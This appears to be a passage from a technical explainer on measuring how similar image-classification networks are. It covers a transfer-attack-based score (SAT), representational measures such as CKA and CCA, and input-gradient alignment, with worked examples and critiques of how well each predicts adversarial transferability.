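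The attacks ranked the pairs in similar orders but gave very different scores. The ranges below are approximate readings from the study's plots. MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are attacks designed to transfer well, and low-frequency PGD restricts the perturbation to smooth patterns.

| Attack | SAT | Average two-way transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 1.75–3.25 | 6–26% |
| PGD | 2.0–3.4 | 7–30% |
| Low-frequency PGD | 3.2–3.6 | 25–37% |
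| MI-FGSM | 3.7–4.2 | 40–67% |
| VMI-FGSM | 4.0–4.6 | 55–99% |

The least similar pair under MI-FGSM has a higher score than the most similar pair under PGD. A SAT of 3.7 therefore has no fixed meaning, and scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same attack and settings. Even the ranking may not hold for every attack, since *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* found a reversal under LinBP.

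The score also depends on the perturbation budget. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PGD attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 transferred to three newer networks at an average rate of 2.8% with a budget of 4/255 and 6.2% with a budget of 16/255. This difference is 0.8 on SAT's scale, larger than the 0.54 gap between the scores for ResNet-50s with different training regimes and those for networks with different architectures.

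Sampling error is less of a concern. Hwang and colleagues scored ConvNeXt-T against Swin-T on ten samples of images. The standard deviation of the average transfer rate was 1.88 percentage points with 500 images, 1.05 with 1,000 and 0.77 with 5,000. For pairs with a transfer rate between 15% and 30%, a standard deviation of 0.77 points corresponds to 0.03 to 0.05 on SAT's scale. Differences of a few hundredths between pairs are therefore not worth interpreting, but a difference of half a unit is much larger than the sampling error.

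### Whether SAT helps to choose an ensemble

There is no true measure of similarity to check SAT against, so Hwang and colleagues tested whether it was useful for other tasks, mainly building ensembles. Across all 2,346 pairs of networks, those with higher SAT tended to have a smaller reduction in error when combined (correlation −0.32).

This correlation is modest, though the authors call it strong. Its square is 0.10, so SAT accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how much an ensemble gains. The p-value is close to zero mainly because there are so many pairs. Each network appears in 68 of them, so the calculation also overstates the evidence if it treats the pairs as independent.

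Choosing each member from a different SAT cluster gains as little over random choice for ensembles of two, three or four networks as it did for the ensembles of five described earlier. The table gives the reduction in error for both ways of choosing members.

| Members | Different SAT clusters | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.84% | 7.78% |
| 3 | 11.20% | 11.11% |
| 4 | 13.00% | 12.90% |
| 5 | 14.11% | 14.01% |

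The networks' average error is around 19%, so a further reduction of 0.10 points adds about 0.02 points of accuracy, or roughly ten of the 50,000 images in the full validation set. The results have no error margins, so even the direction of such a small difference is uncertain.

Hwang and colleagues also clustered the networks by their 13 listed components, which requires no attacks. They report that SAT performed best, which is true when each method draws ensemble members from different clusters. But with four and five members, the largest error reductions, 13.03% and 14.37%, came from ensembles whose members all belonged to the same component-based cluster. The most diverse ensembles chosen by SAT reduced the error by 13.00% and 14.11%. If diversity in the listed components were what helped, one would expect the opposite result. The results also suggest that other properties of the chosen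 networks can matter more than their diversity.

They also compared SAT with two measures of decision boundaries, one by Somepalli and others and one by Tramèr and others. Only SAT was clearly related to ensemble performance, but the comparison covered just eight networks because Tramèr's measure often failed to converge. Eight networks give only 28 pairs, and many of those pairs share a network, so the result is weak evidence for ranking the three measures. Somepalli's measure could be run on the full set of networks, where its best five-member ensembles reduced the error by 14.05%, only 0.06 percentage points less than SAT's.

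Hwang and colleagues also retrained the 69 networks to recognise flowers and kept the 16 that reached at least 95% accuracy. Pairs that were more similar on ImageNet tended to make worse ensembles on the flower images. SAT scores from one dataset can therefore help predict which pairs will make worse ensembles on another, at least when the networks are retrained from the same ImageNet weights that were scored.

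### Whether SAT helps to choose a teacher

In knowledge distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger or better teacher. Hwang and colleagues trained 25 copies of ViT-Ti, a very small transformer, each with a different teacher. Because ViT-Ti was much less accurate than the teachers, they measured each teacher's similarity to DeiT-S, a larger relative of ViT-Ti, rather than to ViT-Ti itself.

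Across all 25 teachers, greater similarity went with slightly worse students, but the correlation of −0.32 was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Among transformers, however, more similar teachers produced better students (correlation 0.70, p = 0.078). Among the other teachers, more similar ones produced worse students (correlation −0.51, p = 0.030).

The paper suggests that a student can easily follow a similar teacher, while a very different teacher keeps it from overfitting the training data. The best student had a convolutional teacher, and the paper recommends choosing a teacher that differs strongly from the student.

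The evidence for this is thin. The reported p-values imply that only about seven of the teachers were transformers, and a correlation across seven points can change a lot when one point moves. The evidence for a difference between the groups is somewhat stronger. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations, with groups of seven and 18, gives a p-value of about 0.01, but this assumes the authors planned the split before they saw the results. The experiment also can't show that similarity is responsible, because the teachers differ in many other ways. Teacher accuracy seems an unlikely explanation, since its correlation with student performance was only 0.049.

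### Where the scale breaks down

SAT relies on an attack almost always working on its own source network. This is a safe assumption for an ordinary network, whose score with itself is close to 4.6, but not for a robust one. If a white-box attack on a robust network R succeeds on 20% of images, R's score with itself is only ln 20, or 3.0. Now suppose attacks from R fool an ordinary network on 60% of images, and attacks from that network fool R on 5%. The average is 32.5% and SAT is 3.5, so R would appear more similar to the ordinary network than to itself.

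Hwang and colleagues tested five robust ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and found an average SAT of 3.15, which corresponds to a transfer rate of 23%. They compared this with the 3.27 for ordinary ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, and concluded that the choice of adversarial training method matters about as much as the choice of ordinary training regime. But the robust networks have a lower maximum score, because even white-box attacks succeed on them less often. If white-box attacks succeeded on 40% of images, for example, a transfer rate of 23% would be more than half the maximum, and the networks would be quite similar. Interpreting the score therefore requires the white-box rates, and dividing by them, as in Wang and colleagues' normalised rate, would make the comparison fairer.

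Scores also depend on the dataset and on the networks being about equally accurate. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Hwang and colleagues compared a fully trained network with versions from earlier in training. SAT was 2.84 at epoch 0 and 4.46 after 20 of the 180 epochs (passes through the training data). Even the epoch-0 score is higher than the 2.73 average between accurate ImageNet networks of different architectures. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that SAT is meant for networks of similar accuracy, so these scores can't be used to conclude that the epoch-0 network is more like the finished one than the ImageNet networks are like each other.

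### The problem of circularity

SAT agrees almost by construction with the transfer rates used to compute it. If SAT is computed with PGD on 5,000 images and then compared with PGD transfer on the same images, the rates are being compared with the logarithm of their own average, so any disagreement comes only from the logarithm and the difference between the two directions. The finding that pairs with higher SAT give the same wrong answers more often after an attack is also weak support for SAT, because when an attack fools both networks more often, they have more chances to agree on a wrong class.

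A prediction becomes informative when something changes between computing the score and testing it:

- **The attack.** The correlation of 0.98 between PGD and AutoAttack is a real prediction of this kind. It would be most useful when the second attack is expensive. PatchFool, for example, needs changes to the source network's code, and BIA trains a new image generator for each source architecture.
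- **The data.** The flower experiment changed the dataset, but it measured ensemble error. Testing whether ImageNet SAT predicts transfer between the retrained networks would be a natural next step.
- **The networks.** A new network has no SAT until somebody attacks it or tests attacks on it. The regression on architectural components could in principle predict its scores, but Hwang and colleagues used the regression only to rank the components and did not report how well it predicts networks left out of the fit.

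Such tests also need a baseline, because a network that is easy to fool with PGD is probably easy to fool with AutoAttack, whichever source network the attacks come from. A correlation across pairs can therefore be high even if SAT measures nothing specific to the pairs. A fair baseline predicts each pair's result using only each network's average transfer rate as a source and as a target. SAT is informative about similarity to the extent that it improves on that prediction.

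There seems to be little published work from 2025 or 2026 that applies SAT or tests it independently. Related papers from 2025 use measures that do not depend on transfer rates. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares the most similar layers of two networks and uses regression to predict transfer under specific conditions. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) studies attacks made using several source networks at once and measures the diversity of those networks by the similarity of their gradients. Because these measures are calculated without transfer rates, they can fail to predict transfer, so a correct prediction is more informative.

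## Comparing internal representations

Researchers can compare the inner layers of two networks by giving both the same unaltered images and scoring how similarly their neurons respond. This takes less computation than an attack, because recording activations takes one pass through a network per image, while a 50-step PGD attack takes 50. The score is limited as a predictor of transfer because it measures how the networks represent unaltered images, not the altered images that an attack produces.

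### From activations to a score

1. Choose $N$ inputs and give them to both networks in the same order.
2. Choose the layers. Many studies use only the penultimate layer, which feeds the final classification layer. Others record every layer.
3. Record the activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each channel, which researchers often flatten into one long row. A layer with 256 channels on a 14×14 grid then has 50,176 columns.
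4. Centre the table by subtracting each column's mean from that column.
5. Compute the similarity score for each pair of layers.
6. If there are several layers, reduce the resulting table of scores to one number.

Below, $X$ and $Y$ are the centred tables for a layer of each network. The measures differ mainly in which changes to these tables leave the score unchanged.

### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

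Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

$$\rho_1=\max_{w,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\,Yv)$$

Canonical correlation analysis then repeats the search, each time requiring weighted sums of activations that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has one correlation for each neuron in the smaller layer. The score is the mean of these correlations, or of their squares. Rotating a layer's activations or rescaling individual neurons does not change the score, because the weights can compensate.

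This flexibility is a problem when there are few inputs relative to neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that a measure with this property can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided their activations are not redundant. With 1,000 images and 2,048 neurons per layer, CCA can find a perfect match between almost any two layers, even if one network is untrained.

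Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first finds each layer's principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. It keeps enough of them to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and applies CCA to those. This removes many small, noisy directions, but the remaining directions all count equally, regardless of how much variance each accounts for.

### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching neurons. For each network, it measures how similar every pair of inputs is and then compares the two sets of similarities. With the linear version, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their rows, so the tables of similarities are $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$. The score is

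$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Both forms give the same number. The first compares pairs of inputs and the second compares pairs of neurons, so the second is faster when there are more inputs than neurons.

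Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if the layers being compared from two networks arrange the inputs identically, up to rotation, reflection and overall scale. The layers can have different numbers of neurons. Unlike canonical correlation analysis (CCA), CKA can change when the activations of single neurons are rescaled relative to the others.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on a task with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they used the measures to find the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten.

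| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

This result did much to make CKA the usual choice, but it depends on the kind of network, since all the measures did reasonably well on transformers. The test also checks only whether a measure can find the matching layer. It doesn't show how similar two networks are if their matching layers score 0.9, or whether they would fail on the same altered images.

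### What a high CKA can hide

Suppose network X has one feature and network Y has two. On four images, their activations are:

| Image | X | Y, first feature | Y, second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every column already averages zero. X's feature has a dot product of 4 with Y's first feature and 0 with its second, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{4^2+0^2}{4\times\sqrt{4^2+4^2}}=\frac{16}{22.6}=0.71$$

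Now triple Y's first feature, so that its values are 3 and −3:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{12^2+0^2}{4\times\sqrt{36^2+4^2}}=\frac{144}{144.9}=0.99$$

The networks now look almost identical, although Y still has its second feature, which separates image 1 from image 2, and X can't separate them. If Y's later layers rely on this feature, an attack that reverses it could change Y's prediction without necessarily affecting X, which lacks the feature.

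Tripling the first feature doesn't have to change what Y does, either. If the next layer divides its weights for that feature by three, Y gives the same output as before for every possible image. The CKA changes, but Y's input gradients, its adversarial examples and the transfer rates between X and Y all stay the same.

More generally, if Y's first feature is $a$ times its original size, CKA is $a^2/\sqrt{a^4+1}$:

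| Size of first feature | Second feature's share of Y's variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.99 |

CCA doesn't detect the extra feature in any of these cases. It averages over the neurons of the smaller layer, and X's only neuron has a perfect match in Y, so the score is always 1.

Real layers have hundreds of directions, and Kornblith and colleagues show how CKA weights them:

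$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

Each $u_i$ is the pattern of one principal component across the inputs, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance that component explains. The term $\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2$ is the overlap between a component of one network and a component of the other. High-variance components dominate the score because the overlaps are multiplied by the variances.

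Two networks can share only a small part of their representations. The penultimate layer of the CIFAR-10 networks had 64 units, but copies trained from different starting weights had only about ten dimensions in common, about as many as there are classes. The shared directions were mainly those with the largest variance, so CKA could be high even though most of the remaining directions differed.

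A direction along which activations vary little across ordinary photographs can still affect the loss strongly if later layers give it large weights, and PGD can then exploit it. CKA may still be related to transfer, for example if most successful attacks move images along the high-variance directions that separate the classes. Determining whether it is related requires comparing CKA scores with measured transfer rates.

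### Mutual nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score uses only the inputs that lie closest together. For each input $i$, one finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, $\mathcal N_k^X(i)$ and $\mathcal N_k^Y(i)$, and calculates the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{NN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal N_k^X(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

Some studies divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that appear in either list, which gives the Jaccard similarity. If five of ten neighbours match, dividing by the list length gives 5/10 = 0.50 and the Jaccard version gives 5/15 = 0.33, so studies need to report which version they used. Both versions usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two rows. Rotating or uniformly scaling a layer therefore doesn't change the score, and neither does any change in distances that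 leaves the neighbour lists the same.

A third version combines the two approaches. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives a formula, credited to Huh and others (2024), that calculates CKA using only pairs of inputs that are mutual neighbours in both networks:

$$\mathrm{CKNNA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

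The bars mark centred tables. The factor $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if inputs $i$ and $j$ are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks, and 0 otherwise. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 for every pair, the result is ordinary CKA.

Comparing nearest neighbours doesn't solve the problem in the four-image example. If Y's first feature is even slightly larger than its second, every image has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the score for $k=1$ is 1. CKA is still only 0.77 when the first feature is 1.1 times its original size.

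With more images, the two measures can disagree in the other direction. Suppose both networks divide 400 images into the same two tight groups of 200, but each network arranges the images at random within a group. CKA is close to 1 because the large-scale arrangement is the same. But an image's ten nearest neighbours in each network are a random ten of the other 199 in its group, so the two networks share an average of about 0.5 neighbours out of ten, which gives a score of about 5%.

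A nearest-neighbour score can detect fine differences that CKA misses, but some of those differences may be noise. With $k$ neighbours and $N$ inputs, the expected score for two unrelated networks is about $k/(N-1)$, or 0.1% for ten neighbours among 10,000 inputs. Scores from studies with different $k$ or $N$ are not directly comparable.

The table summarises which changes affect each score.

| Measure | Rotating the layer or reordering neurons | Scaling the whole layer | Scaling individual neurons |
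|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| SVCCA | No effect | No effect | Can change the score |
| Linear CKA | No effect | No effect | Can change the score |
| Nearest neighbours, by cosine | No effect | No effect | Can change the score |

### How reliable the scores are

With too few inputs, CKA is high even for unrelated networks. If two layers of $D$ neurons each have independent random activations on $N$ inputs, the expected score is about $D/(N+D)$. For 2,048 neurons, that is 0.80 with 500 images and still 0.17 with 10,000. The bias is usually smaller in trained networks because most of the variance in their activations lies in far fewer than $D$ directions.

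The bias comes largely from the diagonals of $K$ and $L$, which compare each input with itself. These entries are large and positive in every network, so they look like agreement. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses a corrected estimator that sets them to zero. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the tables without their diagonals and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, it is

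$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(N-1)(N-2)}-\frac{2}{N-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

The corrected CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. It averages about zero for unrelated networks and can be slightly negative. The same study averages $H$ over small batches of images, so the activations for a whole dataset don't have to fit in memory at once. Klabunde and colleagues stress the correction in their survey, especially for layers with more neurons than inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) focuses on the same problem.

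A score also needs enough inputs to be stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared networks on ImageNet samples of 1 to 40 images per class. Linear CKA became stable at 10,000 images, or ten per class. A version of CKA that gives more weight to nearby inputs needed 30,000. A few hundred images are therefore too few for a careful comparison of representations, though they may be enough for a rough transfer rate.

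A few unusual inputs can determine the CKA score, even when there are many inputs. Suppose two networks have one feature each, and over 100 images the features take values of 1 and −1 and are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. Adding one image on which both features equal 30 raises CKA to 0.81. A simple way to check for this is to recompute the score without the inputs that have the largest activations.

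*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) lists this sensitivity to a few inputs among the known problems with CKA, and adds that the choice of inputs can determine the scores of early layers. It also cites Davari and others (2022) for the finding that CKA scores are generally brittle. Davari and others studied how far CKA can change while a network's behaviour stays nearly the same, and the tripled feature above is a very simple example of such a change.

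Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that common measures disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. They propose judging a measure by whether it responds to changes that affect what a network does (sensitivity) and stays the same under changes that don't (specificity). CKA fails both tests in the four-image example. It stays at 0.99 despite a feature that could change Y's predictions, and it rises from 0.71 to 0.99 when Y's behaviour has not changed.

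The ReSi benchmark applies similar tests to networks for graphs, language and vision. No measure did well on all of them, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence that a measure will work in another.

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that high CKA between two layers of a network shows that they preserve a similar geometry, but not that the later layer simply copies the earlier one. When Kornblith and colleagues found that more than half the layers of a very deep network resembled its last layer, they also trained a simple classifier on each layer. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This supports the interpretation that the later layers added little, which CKA alone could not have established.

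### Features that occur together

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, point out that features of an object tend to occur together in natural photographs, so two networks can respond to the same photographs for different reasons. More photographs of the same kind would not solve this problem. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of one network that recognises cats by their eyes and another that recognises them by their ears. Both respond to almost every cat photograph, so CKA is high.

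Two networks can have similar representations of ordinary photographs but different weaknesses, because an attack can separate features that normally occur together. If one network relies on an animal's eyes and the other on its ears, an attack that changes the pixels around the eyes might fool the first network but not transfer to the second.

Jones and colleagues use image inversion to separate such features. It starts with a target image $x$ and a seed image $s$ from another class, and changes the seed's pixels until the network represents it almost as it represents the target. With $f$ for the network's penultimate layer, the procedure minimises

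$$\frac{\lVert f(s)-f(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}$$

The inverted image contains the features the network needs to produce the target's representation, but not necessarily the other features that normally appear with them. If a second network relies on different features, it should represent the inverted image and the target differently. The researcher therefore computes the similarity score on inverted images instead of photographs. Each pair of networks has two scores, because either network can generate the images.

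Jones and colleagues found much less similarity across architectures on inverted images than ordinary comparisons suggest. This indicates that correlated features had inflated the earlier scores.

Inversion, however, makes the comparison more like an attack. In the examples that Klabunde and colleagues show, the inverted images for ordinary networks look almost exactly like the seeds, but the network represents them like images from another class, so they closely resemble targeted adversarial examples. If a second network also represents them like the target, the perturbation has in effect transferred. A score computed on inverted images may therefore predict transfer better than ordinary CKA, but partly because it already includes a transfer test. It also loses CKA's advantage of needing little compute, because each image requires many gradient steps.

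### Whether robust networks are more alike

Jones and colleagues also found that networks of different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. They suggest that adversarial training limits which features a network can use, and so pushes different architectures towards the same ones. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) measures whether image changes that leave one network's representation the same also leave another's the same. For ResNets and VGGs adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, this agreement was high even between different architectures.

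The 2025 retest by Klabunde and colleagues supports only part of the claim. Jones and colleagues had relied heavily on CKA and used only ImageNet. The retest used four measures, including CKA and nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity, on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10. It compared networks trained to resist increasingly large perturbations, with the limit set on the total change across the image (the L2 norm) rather than on the change to each pixel.

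| Comparison | Result as robustness increases |
|---|---|
| Representations of ordinary images, ImageNet | More similar on all four measures |
| Representations of ordinary images, other two datasets | Significant increase only in Jaccard similarity |
| Representations of inverted images, all three datasets | More similar |
| Predictions on ordinary images | Agreement falls |
| Predictions on inverted images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | Agreement rises |

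The increase on ImageNet is therefore not an artefact of CKA, but it doesn't generalise reliably to other datasets. The fall in agreement is harder to interpret because robust networks make more mistakes, which gives them more opportunities to disagree.

Lower accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Klabunde and colleagues removed the final classification layers from the most robust ImageNet networks and trained new ones on the same representations. The new versions were less accurate than the originals but agreed with one another more often, except in some pairs that included a ResNet-18. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the final layer, which a comparison of penultimate layers leaves out.

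They also compared images on which two robust networks agreed with images on which they disagreed. If CKA tracked the differences that affect predictions, it should have been lower for the images on which the networks disagreed. Instead, CKA and two of the other measures were higher. Jaccard similarity was lower, but by less than one neighbour out of ten. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that representational measures are exploratory tools whose findings need checking by other means.

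### Reducing a table of layers to one number

Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another gives a table of scores. The simplest summary is the mean of the whole table, but this mixes comparisons between layers that do very different work. Even two identical networks don't get a score of 1. Suppose a network has three layers, with a CKA of 0.5 between neighbouring layers and 0.2 between the first and last. Comparing the network with itself gives a mean of

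$$\frac{3\times1+4\times0.5+2\times0.2}{9}=0.6$$

The mean therefore depends partly on how much the layers within each network resemble one another. This is a particular problem when comparing robust and ordinary networks. *Understanding Robust Learning* (2022) found that the layers of robust networks are less specialised. If those layers also resemble one another more, the mean could rise even if corresponding layers match no more closely.

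*Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024) instead averages only the diagonal when comparing one network's activations on two datasets. This works when the two sets of activations come from the same number of layers. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, by Klause and Bunzel, proposes Diagonal Box Similarity (DBS) for networks of different depths.

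DBS draws the straightest possible line of cells from one corner of the table to the opposite corner, so that it pairs layers at about the same relative depth. It places a box around each cell on the line, extending $r$ cells in every direction, and averages all the cells that fall in at least one box:

$$\mathrm{DBS}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{(i,j)\in U}|S_{ij}|$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the CKA between layer $i$ of one network and layer $j$ of the other, and $U$ is the set of cells in the boxes. Each cell counts once, even where boxes overlap.

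Klause and Bunzel compared 20 convolutional networks from the torchvision library. Scores for individual pairs of layers ranged from 0.02 to 0.99 and tended to fall with distance from the diagonal. The mean of the whole table for each pair of networks varied much less, from 0.32 for VGG11 with batch normalisation and DenseNet-201 to 0.57 for SqueezeNet and MNASNet. DBS with a box size of 5 ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and made the similarity within the VGG, ResNet and RegNet families easier to see.

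A wider range of scores does not by itself show that a measure is better, since noise can also spread scores out. Klause and Bunzel chose the box size based on the results for 19 sizes, so the clearer family pattern partly results from that choice.

Boxes of a fixed size also cover a smaller share of the table for deeper networks. If size 5 means $r=5$, the boxes include layers up to ten positions apart. They cover 78% of the table for two 20-layer networks, which makes DBS close to the ordinary mean, but only 10% for two 200-layer networks. Because scores are higher near the diagonal, pairs of deeper networks may get a higher DBS just because the boxes exclude more of their table. Setting $r$ as a fraction of the number of layers would reduce this problem.

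Both summaries depend on which parts of a network are counted as layers. The study includes dropout layers, which normally do nothing outside training, so their activations duplicate those of the layer before. It also counts PyTorch's DataParallel as the first layer of every network and finds that it has the highest similarity of any layer type. But DataParallel wraps the whole network, and its output is normally the network's final output, so some of the high similarity attributed to the first layer may be similarity between the networks' predictions. Before averaging, a researcher should remove wrappers and duplicate layers and choose comparable points in each network, such as the end of each block.

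## Comparing input gradients and decision boundaries

Input gradients and decision boundaries describe how a network responds to changes in pixels. Comparing networks' representations of unaltered images does not capture this. For very small perturbations, a short derivation links input gradients to adversarial transferability.

### Why gradients govern transfer for small steps

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the target's loss on an image that someone has altered to fool the source. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the input gradients of the source and target at the original image $x$. For a small change $\delta$, the target's loss is approximately

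$$L_t(x+\delta)\approx L_t(x)+\delta^\top g_t$$

Suppose the budget $\epsilon$ limits the total length of the change (its L2 norm). The best attack on the source, under the same approximation, moves the image by $\epsilon$ along the source's gradient. Substituting this step gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta L_t\approx\epsilon\,\frac{g_s^\top g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert_2}=\epsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert_2\,\cos(g_s,g_t)$$

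With a budget of 0.5, a target gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.3, the loss rises by 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. A white-box attack on the target has a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by 1.0. The length of the source's gradient has no effect because the attack uses only its direction.

Most image attacks have a budget per pixel instead. For the one-step attack, the rise is then

$$\Delta L_t\approx\epsilon\sum_i\mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\,g_{t,i}\;\le\;\epsilon\sum_i|g_{t,i}|$$

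The right-hand side is the rise from a white-box attack, so dividing the left by the right gives a per-pixel version of alignment.

The per-pixel and cosine measures of alignment can disagree. Suppose an image has three pixels, the source's gradient is (0.1, 5, 2) and the target's is (3, −2, 1). The source's signs are all positive, so the per-pixel attack raises the target's loss by (3 − 2 + 1)ε = 2ε, a third of the 6ε that a white-box attack would achieve. But the cosine is −0.38, which would predict a fall in loss. If the networks swap roles, the attack changes the new target's loss by (0.1 − 5 + 2)ε = −2.9ε. Per-pixel alignment, like transfer, therefore depends on which network is the source, while the cosine does not.

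Even a small cosine between two networks' input gradients can matter. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that attacks transferred between networks whose gradients were almost orthogonal. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and two random directions in that space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 is well above chance. To first order, a transferred attack at that cosine needs a perturbation 20 times as large as a white-box attack does to raise the target's loss by the same amount. That may still be within the usual limit on perturbation size if the target's boundary is very close to the image.

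### How well the factors tracked transfer

The formula has two factors, the length of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's. Demontis and colleagues add a third, the variability of the source's loss. They train the source on different samples of the same kind of data and calculate the variance of its loss at a given image. If the loss varies a lot, an attack may exploit a peak that only one trained copy has.

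They tested these factors on telling handwritten 8s from 9s and on detecting Android malware in the DREBIN dataset. They used five types of differentiable model: linear support vector machines (SVMs), SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and small neural networks. Each type had a strongly and a weakly regularised version, meaning that training penalised complexity more or less heavily.

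| Finding | Digits | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better | All five types, p < 0.01 | All five types, p < 0.01 |
| Strongly regularised sources had less variable losses, and their attacks transferred better | All five types, p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 for both SVMs and ridge, 0.02 for logistic regression and neural networks |
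| Better-aligned pairs had transfer closer to white-box success | Significant correlation | Same pattern |

Each p-value comes from ten repetitions, so 0.02 means that nine of them gave the same result. That consistency is impressive, but the p-values test the effect of regularisation, which changes more than gradient length or loss variability, so they don't isolate the effect of either. Gradient length also can't be used to rank different types of model by vulnerability. On the digits, the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

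Of the three factors, only alignment describes a pair of models. On the digits, it correlated with how similar the perturbations computed on the two models were, and with the ratio of the target's error under a transfer attack to its error under a white-box attack. These correlations support the derivation, but only for small models and two-class tasks.

Attacks can transfer to a target that has no gradient. Random forests combine many decision trees, whose yes-or-no rules are not differentiable. On the digits, small perturbations made on other models fooled the forests. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on malware, where the attack could add at most 30 of 5,000 features and was unlikely to affect every tree.

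The formula also implies that no transferred attack can outperform a white-box attack, which is false for larger perturbations. Demontis and colleagues found that transferred attacks did better than white-box attacks in some tests of poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data. They suggest that a source model with a smoother loss can lead the attack to a better solution than the target's irregular loss would.

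### Measuring alignment in practice

A careful measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose images that both networks classify correctly, ideally the same ones as in the transfer test.
2. Compute both gradients with respect to the same original pixels, including each network's resizing and normalisation in the calculation. Switch off dropout and other sources of randomness.
3. Calculate the cosine for each image and then average the cosines. Averaging the gradients first would give the most weight to images with the largest gradients.
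4. Report the spread as well as the mean. A mean of 0.1 could come from a cosine of 0.1 on every image, or from 1 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest.
5. As a control, compare the source's gradient on one image with the target's on another. This shows how much alignment comes from general habits, such as greater sensitivity at the centre of the picture.

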